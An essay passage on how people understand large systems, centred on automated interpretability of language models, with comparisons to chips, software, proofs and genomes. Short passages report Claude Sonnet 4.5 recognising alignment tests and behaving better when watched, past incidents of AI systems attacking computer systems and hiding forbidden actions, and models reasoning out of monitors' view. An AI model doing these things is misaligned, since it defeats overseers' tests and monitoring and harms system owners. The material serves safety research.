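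## Large language models: describing millions of neurons by machine

Jonas and Kording could record everything that happened in the 6502, and they still needed a textbook account of the chip to tell which of their results were meaningful. Researchers can record language models just as completely, but they have no such account and far more parts to examine. They now use other AI models for much of the work, since these can at least describe the parts one by one.

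### How a machine describes a neuron

Suppose one neuron in a language model responds to mentions of Colorado, but nobody knows this yet. Automated interpretability finds out roughly as follows:

1. A program runs the model on a huge collection of text and records the neuron's output, called its activation, at every token (a word or part of a word).
2. It picks out the passages with the strongest activations. These might mention Denver, Boulder and Aspen.
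3. An AI model reads those passages and writes a short description, such as "places in Colorado".
4. Another AI model sees only the description and some new passages, and predicts where the neuron will fire, meaning where it will have a strong activation.
5. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations and scores the description.

The last two steps matter most, because an AI model can write a plausible description of almost any set of passages. The description "American places" would wrongly predict that the neuron activates on Ohio, while "Denver" would fail to predict that it activates on Boulder.

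People could do all this for a few neurons, but the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.33 million, judging by the measurements in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Describing them at ten minutes each would take one person about 222,000 hours, or 111 years at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred people would need a little over a year, and Google would probably have released another model by then.

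OpenAI tried the automated method in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Nick Cammarata, who started the project while working at OpenAI, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, counted as interpretable even by the project's most generous measure.

GPT-4 may have been bad at writing descriptions, but people struggled too. In the same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not think of any hypothesis about it.

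### Why neurons seemed tangled

Many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and that these patterns overlap.

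Two neurons can store three concepts this way, provided their outputs can be negative, as they can in most current models:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Whales | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect whales by multiplying the two outputs by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. The total is about 1 for whales and −0.5 for chess or tax law, so if the neuron turns negative totals into zero, it responds only to whales. Detectors for chess and tax law work the same way. A passage about both chess and whales weakens both detectors' responses to 0.5, but few passages combine the two, so the network gains a third concept with little loss of accuracy. However, anyone who studies neuron 1 alone finds that it reacts to all three subjects for no apparent reason.

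If superposition is common, researchers have to recover the patterns before they can study them. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then approximates the original activations from that list. Training rewards a close match and penalises using many features at once. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would turn the activations of the two neurons into three features, one for each subject. Researchers can then describe features with the same automated loop they use for neurons.

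The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. Researchers measure how much this matters by putting the rebuilt activations into the model and seeing how much its loss rises. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so worse predictions mean a higher loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that many people outside the field had missed this because a small rise in loss can mean a big drop in ability. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since each further reduction in loss takes more training than the one before.

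Researchers also risk finding features that mean nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so any patterns the methods find must come from the text, the network's basic design or the methods themselves. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is, as other sciences do.

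### Tracing one answer through Claude

A description of each part does not show how the parts produce an answer. Anthropic made the best-known attempt to find that out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced individual computations in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a stand-in for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features. For a given prompt, a program calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, and discarded the weak connections. A person then studied the remaining diagram, grouped features that seemed to do the same job, and proposed an explanation. The researchers tested the explanation by changing some of the features inside the real model and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

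In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step about the state and had not just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

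Another prompt asked for 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which it had not used. The tracing therefore revealed a method that nobody could have learned about by asking the model.

But Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for one prompt, even one of only tens of words, and that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. At three hours per prompt, each useful explanation would take about 12 hours of work. The published cases came from the successes, and even those explained only part of what the model was doing. The diagrams also left out attention, the step that determines which earlier tokens the model draws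 on.

### Goodfire's case for single neurons

In a 26,000-word essay in October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

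Researchers had found many of their examples of superposition in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with now-standard design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The original neurons had apparently been hard to interpret because of faults in the old design, and weak tools had made the problem worse.

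Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car. This result is unexpected if networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run short of neurons, since the smallest versions should then do so the most.

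The essay gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata counts positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent extra jobs turned out to be offshoots of the main one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other oddities came from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to fire in unrelated places because the software analyzed only the preceding text, and the next word was often "boat".

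The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and use different definitions, so the change from one to the other is not a fiftyfold improvement. OpenAI's researchers scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata judged how many jobs a neuron had. Cammarata acknowledges that the second kind of figure depends on how many weak activations someone includes and on what counts as one job, and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

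Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a single fact wrong, so a fact can still be spread across many neurons even when each one is readable.

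### What Goodfire tested

The technical results followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another model from Alibaba. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its neurons are grouped into experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token and the others stay idle, except for a shared expert that is always on.

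**Removing weak activations.** For each token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of the neurons at any one time.

The 2.9% rise is an average over many tokens. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%, a small change. But the same average would result if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the right token became about 330 times less likely in the remaining 1%. Weak activations could therefore be important in rare situations while having little effect on the average. The test also shows only that a few neurons account for most of the model's performance, not whether anyone can explain what those neurons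 do.

To count how many jobs each neuron does, the team traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then sorted its activity into groups they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Rare modes are the hardest to assess this way, because one that contributes almost nothing on ordinary text might still determine the answer to an unusual question.

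**Predicting when a neuron fires.** AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. Describing a tennis neuron as a "sport" neuron would score well on it, because the description is wrong only on passages about other sports, such as football or golf, and few random passages mention any sport. An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron seldom fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, then in a million passages the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out nearly 50,000.

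In a harder test, a model used a neuron's description to estimate its activation at each token, in stretches of text where the real neuron was strongly active. The team removed the neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then measured how much of the damage the estimates could repair. The estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron added 100 units of loss (prediction error) and at most 80 were recoverable, the estimates would have recovered about 58.

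A description that does this captures a good deal of what the neuron contributes, so the result is more impressive than the 95%. It still leaves out about a quarter, and it covers only strong activations. The score also measures the effect of replacing a single neuron, so it doesn't show how quickly errors would build up if simulated values replaced thousands of neurons that feed into one another.

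**Testing descriptions with new text.** The team also used the descriptions to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A loose summary of the known examples would be unlikely to produce such passages. The result shows that the described subject can activate the neuron, but not that it is the only thing that can.

All of these tests work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

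### What the critics dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collected reactions to Cammarata's essay before the technical paper came out. Some researchers were delighted, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and said it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

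Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far. Cammarata considered the essay good news but not a full solution, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Cammarata also thought that people working on AI safety were short of optimism and that the results gave them some reason for it.

The November paper partly answers Potts, because it replaced a hunch with measurements that other people can repeat. It has less bearing on Hilton's complaint. Hilton's 0.01% is an expert's estimate, and there is no agreed way to measure what fraction of a model people understand, so the exact figure isn't reliable. But it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could label nearly every neuron correctly and still be unable to explain how the model writes a working program or why it refuses a request, just as a list of a company's employees and job titles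 doesn't explain why it launched a product. Most of what people want to know about a model concerns how its neurons work together, and Goodfire has published much less evidence on that. Hilton was also talking about the top models, whose weights are not public. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so it is plausible that the results extend to closed models, though outsiders can't check.

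Another objection concerns the text Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026), praised the work but noted that people took up interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen before. A description that holds on ordinary documents may fail in those situations. The post suggests testing the methods on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, odd strings known to make models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. It also proposes that any explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

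The most detailed challenge came at the end of November from inneratom-ai, who repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Goodfire's published figures for that test all came from one model. The new study turned the question round. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no router and use all of their neurons for every token. These are the results for the four dense families:

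| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The *share* of neurons that a model needs fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, which fits Goodfire's account of larger models as increasingly selective. But Gemma 3's total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the *number* needed for each token still rose about twenty times. The number rose in all four model families, though they cover different ranges of size, so the increases are hard to compare.

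This does not show that any individual neuron is tangled. According to Cammarata, a larger network has more specialised neurons, and it may use more of them at once to represent the same text in finer detail. The finding matters more for explaining a whole answer. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one token would involve about 286,000 of them, and an answer usually has hundreds of tokens.

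The study also re-examined the model Goodfire had used. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, all of whose neurons stayed on. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to stay within the same limit to 12%. Both figures are larger than Goodfire's but still a small minority, so its main point holds.

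A further problem may affect mixture-of-experts models in general. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will look like specialists in law whatever they do, because they receive little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard grouping program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This check has not yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may differ. The claim that 90% of poles have one main job is also untested, though inneratom-ai plans to test it.

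### Why two laboratories changed direction

Two of the largest interpretability teams had meanwhile moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda and seven colleagues announced the first change in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that progress in ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. They also wrote that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which is how large models act over many steps in complicated settings.

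They listed several obstacles. One was superposition, especially where a concept is spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders still had sizeable errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure what the disabled part was doing. An answer now often depends on a long chain of reasoning, with some randomness in the choice of each token and calls to outside tools, which makes the whole computation far more complex than a single pass through the network. Networks designed from the start to be interpretable looked too expensive to compete with the leading models.

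If Goodfire's results hold up, they would weaken the first of these obstacles and perhaps make the second irrelevant, since researchers who study neurons directly don't need an autoencoder. The results do little about the other obstacles, which may be why Nanda did not think the essay changed the big picture.

The team also thought it had been measuring its progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not. Autoencoders did prove good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals inside a model for whether it has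 information about a particular person or place. Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a concrete task that resembles the real goal, trying the simplest method first, and judging every approach by whether it helps.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple subtraction.

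The team called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more by working on something else. It did not say that the goal was impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. Nanda was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarized Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

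A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained the Anthropic team's own change. For most of its history, the team had aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons given at the start of the post concern urgency more than disappointment.

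Developers may soon learn less from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which many current safety checks rely on. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have to monitor activations directly, and Lindsey wants the tools for this to be working and evaluated before developers depend on them.

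The other pressure comes from past incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led a model to do this, and they may not be able to find out from the record of what it wrote. Lindsey says that the team has recently put a lot of effort into such investigations, and that it also wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's later behaviour. The team still does some basic research, including attempts to describe what happens inside models in coarser or finer detail than single components.

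## What the cases share and where they differ

Prediction, repair and explanation are different abilities, and few groups are equally good at all of them. A chip company can explain its processor block by block but can't repair a faulty circuit after manufacture. A software team can often end an outage before anyone knows the cause. Geneticists can identify the exact DNA letter that causes a disorder doctors can't cure.

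| | Chips | Large codebases | Machine-checked proofs | Human genome | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone design it? | Yes | Yes, piece by piece over decades | Yes, though AI wrote much of the longest ones | No | People designed the training, which set the weights |
| Is there a specification? | Yes, mostly in prose | Partly, in interfaces and tests | Yes, the formal statement | No | For some of the behaviour, but not for the parts |
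| How separable are the parts? | Very, except in timing, heat and power | Mostly, with some hidden dependencies | Almost completely, apart from shared definitions | Partly | Disputed |
| What checks an answer? | Simulation, proof and the finished chip | Tests, type checkers and staged release | A kernel, plus people who read the statement | Experiments and patients' records | Predictions about new text, and changes to internal parts |
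| Can the group predict? | Results, yes; leaks, less well | The effects of most small changes | Yes, for anything the theorem covers | The effects of some variants | Typical behaviour better than rare behaviour |
| Can it repair? | Before manufacture | Usually | Usually | Seldom | By retraining, and sometimes by changing activations |
| Can it explain? | Yes, block by block | Yes, if someone can recover the reasons | Each step, but not always the main idea | Many single-gene disorders, few common traits | Some answers, in part |
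| Characteristic failure | A property that nobody specified | A dependency that nobody knew about | A proof of the wrong statement, or one that nobody can explain | A copied label that nobody tested | A plausible description that fails in unusual cases |

The 6502 processor belongs with the chips, although Jonas and Kording deliberately studied it as if nobody had designed it. Language models fit none of the older patterns. Researchers can observe a network as exactly as they can a chip. But *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that they have to study it the way natural scientists study something nobody designed.

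Having a specification seems to help more than having a designer. Volunteers could check the Riemann archive quickly because the statement to check was short and already existed. Geneticists have no specification for the genome, but they can still check narrow claims about it, such as whether one variant disrupts one genetic message.

### Devices that all the groups use

Every group splits its system into parts and gives each person a few of them. Chip designers, programmers and mathematicians choose the boundaries between parts, but geneticists and interpretability researchers have to find them. The units they start with (genes and neurons) may not match the parts that have a recognisable function.

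Each part also needs a name or address that stays the same, so that people who never meet can add to what is known about it. Programmers use function names, Lean users use theorem names, and geneticists use a chromosome and a position. A neuron has an address, such as number 512 in layer 20, but only within one model. If the developer trains a new model from scratch, neuron 512 in layer 20 will probably do something unrelated. Geneticists can transfer most annotations to a new version of the reference genome, but descriptions of a model's neurons may last only as long as people use the model.

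Most people who use a part of a large system never look inside it and rely instead on a statement about it. Some of these statements are much more reliable than others. A theorem's statement in Lean holds regardless of how it was proved. A software interface usually holds because tests fail when somebody breaks it. A gene annotation may be a program's guess based on similarity to other genes, and a description of a neuron fits its strong activations better than its weak ones.

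Automatic checks help most when they work on one part at a time. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who later co-wrote the study of chess masters, described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials separately and needs only about 500. An assertion that fails at the moment a chip goes wrong provides the same kind of signal, as does an error message from Lean that points to one line of a proof. Geneticists often have to run an experiment to get such a signal. The signal from a variant that changes height by a millimetre is very weak, which is why researchers needed millions of people to detect so many of these variants.

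Groups also keep records for people who will join later. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* argues that a society retains knowledge even when nobody is passing it on. Version histories, Lean libraries and gene databases retain knowledge this way, but they preserve results better than the reasons behind them.

### Simon's watchmakers

Simon also wanted to explain why so many complex systems consist of parts that have parts of their own. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, the watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current unit.

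Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either of them adds a part. To join *n* parts without interruption, a watchmaker has to add a part this many times on average, counting the work lost to calls:

(1/0.99ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

A unit of ten parts takes about 10.6 additions on average. Hora's watch has 111 such units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the final assembly), so it takes about 1,170 additions. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row, which works about once in 23,000 attempts, so he needs about 2.3 million additions. At one part a second, Hora would finish in about 20 minutes and Tempus in about 27 days.

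That makes Hora about 2,000 times faster. Simon put the figure at 4,000 because his rough calculation counted only five parts of work for each unit Hora attempted, although most attempts reach all ten. He did not want anyone to take the number seriously. He was mainly arguing that complex things evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, so most complex things around us contain such forms.

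The parable also fits people who study or build large systems, because they get interrupted, change jobs and retire. A proved lemma stays proved after its author leaves, just as Hora's finished units stay together when he answers the phone. But when someone leaves a program half understood, that partial understanding tends to be lost, as Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down.

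People can study stable parts separately only if the parts affect one another weakly, a condition Simon called near-decomposability. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

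Simon drew two general conclusions about systems of this kind:

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate. One thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building.

He also described the condition mathematically. Suppose a table lists the cubicles room by room and gives the rate of heat flow between each pair per degree of temperature difference. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and no number outside the blocks exceeds a small value, ε.

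Grouping the parts of a system can greatly reduce the number of pairs to study. A building with 1,000 cubicles has 499,500 pairs of cubicles. If the cubicles are grouped into 100 rooms of ten, there are 45 pairs in each room and 4,950 pairs of rooms. That makes 9,450 pairs altogether, about 2% of the original number, and someone responsible for one room has to consider only the 45 pairs inside it.

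Simon thought that very few conceivable systems meet this condition but that many real ones do. He also thought this impression might be biased, because people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack such a structure and would take too much memory or computation to analyse. People's past success with complex systems may therefore be partly due to which systems they were able to study.

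### Which of the systems divide this way

Formal proofs go further than Simon's condition requires, because nothing inside one finished Lean proof can affect another. Definitions are the exception, since thousands of theorems may depend on one of them.

A processor chip is nearly decomposable in its results but not in its timing. Its blocks hardly affect one another's results except through their interfaces, so engineers can verify those results block by block. But programs that should be isolated from each other share the same cache, and the Spectre attack used the cache's timing to leak secrets from one to another.

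Some links between parts of a software system rarely have any effect, but the effect can be large when it comes. A feature that is supposed to be off may leave a database untouched for months and then overload it within a minute. Heat leaks through a wall all the time, so engineers can measure the leak and decide to ignore it, but they could not have predicted the overload from any average. Simon's second conclusion therefore fails in exactly the cases that cause outages.

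In the genome, weak effects can add up, so a researcher can safely ignore any one of the common variants that affect height but not all of them. Simon's second conclusion is enough for predicting height, which requires only the variants' total effect, but not for explaining it. Joubert syndrome is much closer to Simon's building, because doctors could trace it to one gene without considering most of the others.

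The 6502 meets the condition about as well as any processor, yet Jonas and Kording learned little about how it computes by applying the methods of neuroscience to it. They would have needed to know where the boundaries between its parts were before they could study one part on its own.

Most of the neurons that researchers have examined in language models seem to have one main function, but processing a single token can involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate.

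### The ship's bridge and the chain of experts

Even when a system divides neatly, it isn't obvious who understands the whole. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described his study of a similar question on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Near land, a team of up to ten people worked out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two of them stood on opposite sides of the ship and measured the directions of three landmarks. They reported the directions over an intercom to a recorder, who logged them and read them aloud to a plotter. The plotter drew each direction as a line on a chart. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the third helps catch mistakes, because the lines usually won't meet at one point if somebody has made one.

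Hutchins treated the team and its instruments as a single system that thinks, an approach known as distributed cognition. He argued that a group's mental abilities depend on how it is organised and that nobody could predict them from its members' abilities alone. In his computer simulations, more communication sometimes made groups do worse. That fits Parnas's advice to hide most of a module from the people who use it.

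Hutchins's account of navigation describes an outage call or a chip project well, because people hold different pieces of information and rely on logs and tools for part of the work. Navigation is an easier case, though, since a lone sailor can fix a boat's position, only more slowly, while nobody could verify a modern processor alone. The account is also better at explaining how a group reaches an answer than what anyone in it understands, because a position on a chart needs no further explanation.

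People who rely on their colleagues' conclusions have seldom seen all the evidence for them. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such reliance can be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B has a good reason to believe it too, even if B could not collect, judge or understand the evidence. If relying on others this way were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could examine a smaller share of the evidence.

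B can ask other experts whether A is reliable, but this only makes the chain longer. Hardwig insisted that the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. One of his examples was a measurement in particle physics that took about 280 person-years of work. He thought that either a person can know such a result without having the evidence, or only the community knows it. Philosophers have defended versions of both views. De Ridder argues that scientists depend on one another so heavily that only a collective can fully justify what they know. Uygun Tunç argues in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (2023) that individual experts can know what a collaboration has produced.

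In practice, someone who relies on other people's work often cannot tell where the chain of trust ends. Group theorists trusted John Walter's 1986 proof for 40 years, although it contained a false claim. Many users of enzyme databases trust labels that a program copied from other labels, with no experiment at the end of the chain. A proof assistant makes the chain much shorter, but its check gives reason to believe only that the theorem is true. People can accept a theorem's truth on trust, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can acquire understanding from testimony.

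### Can a group understand?

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) gives a counterexample to the simplest view of when a group understands something, which is when most of its members do. Two historians each know one of the two causes of Rome's fall, and each rejects the other's explanation. Both partly understand why Rome fell, but the pair cannot give a consistent answer.

Boyd proposes that a group understands something when its members together hold the reasons for it and rely on one another to reach an answer none could reach alone. In one of Boyd's imaginary car repair shops, specialists in brakes, engines and wheels trust one another's work and together find the cause of a strange noise. In another, equally skilled mechanics distrust one another, barely communicate and keep rechecking each other's repairs. Boyd says only the first shop understands the noise.

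*Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) puts more weight on what a group can do. In this account, understanding something means having enough of the relevant abilities, such as explaining it in new words, recovering from a mistake and saying what would happen if things were different. The group itself counts as understanding when treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims helps predict what it does, and when nobody can easily trace its abilities to particular members.

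Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, think all this is unnecessary. On their view, "neuroscientists understand how hunger affects aggression" is a loose way of saying that at least one neuroscientist does, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the accepted way. They cite a review article in which one paragraph on the subject draws on twelve papers by 67 people. A single person can read that paragraph and understand the result of their collective work. They accept some odd consequences, such as that astronomers understood the planets' orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory and most of his colleagues rejected it. They claim only that their account does at least as well as its rivals for whole scientific fields, and they take no position on laboratories or other small teams.

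The two sides would probably agree about the Riemann proof on the day of its release, when its reasoning was in a file and no person or group understood it. They would describe the classification of finite simple groups differently, as something the community understood or as something many people each understood in part, but both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

Boyd's emphasis on trust fits some of the cases badly. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean's constant checking let strangers collaborate without trusting one another. Boyd's second shop may fail mainly because its mechanics don't talk to one another.

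The dispute matters in practice when a group has explanations that nobody has read, such as millions of machine-written descriptions of neurons. A large enough collection might count as understanding if understanding is just what the group and its tools can do, but it is only a resource if understanding has to be in somebody's head. In the cases where a group successfully explained part of a system, at least one person could eventually follow that explanation, even though nobody could follow the whole. That supports Khalifa and Goldberg on single questions. But only the group and its tools together can answer almost any such question, one after another.

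### Mistaking access for understanding

People are poor judges of how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with an experiment that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
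3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Researchers call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and have since found it in children and experts.

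One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for either. Ratings may also fall partly because people become more cautious in general, since Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion.

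Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. *You Understand, So I Understand* describes a 2016 study in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave people short news reports about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks. Participants thought they understood a discovery better when they read that scientists understood it, although the reports explained nothing. *Too humble for words* describes related studies in which people with internet access were more confident that they could answer questions without it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* lists six studies in which looking things up made people overrate what they knew, and one that did not find the effect.

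Scientists probably also overestimate how deeply they understand things. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that they may, and Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) discusses evidence that their knowledge has gaps much like everyone else's. Keil thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. Relying on other people's understanding makes large systems manageable, but it may also make people overconfident. A programmer with good code search, or a mathematician with an online guide to the Riemann proof, can easily mistake an explanation they could look up for one they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will get worse as AI makes explanations easier to obtain.

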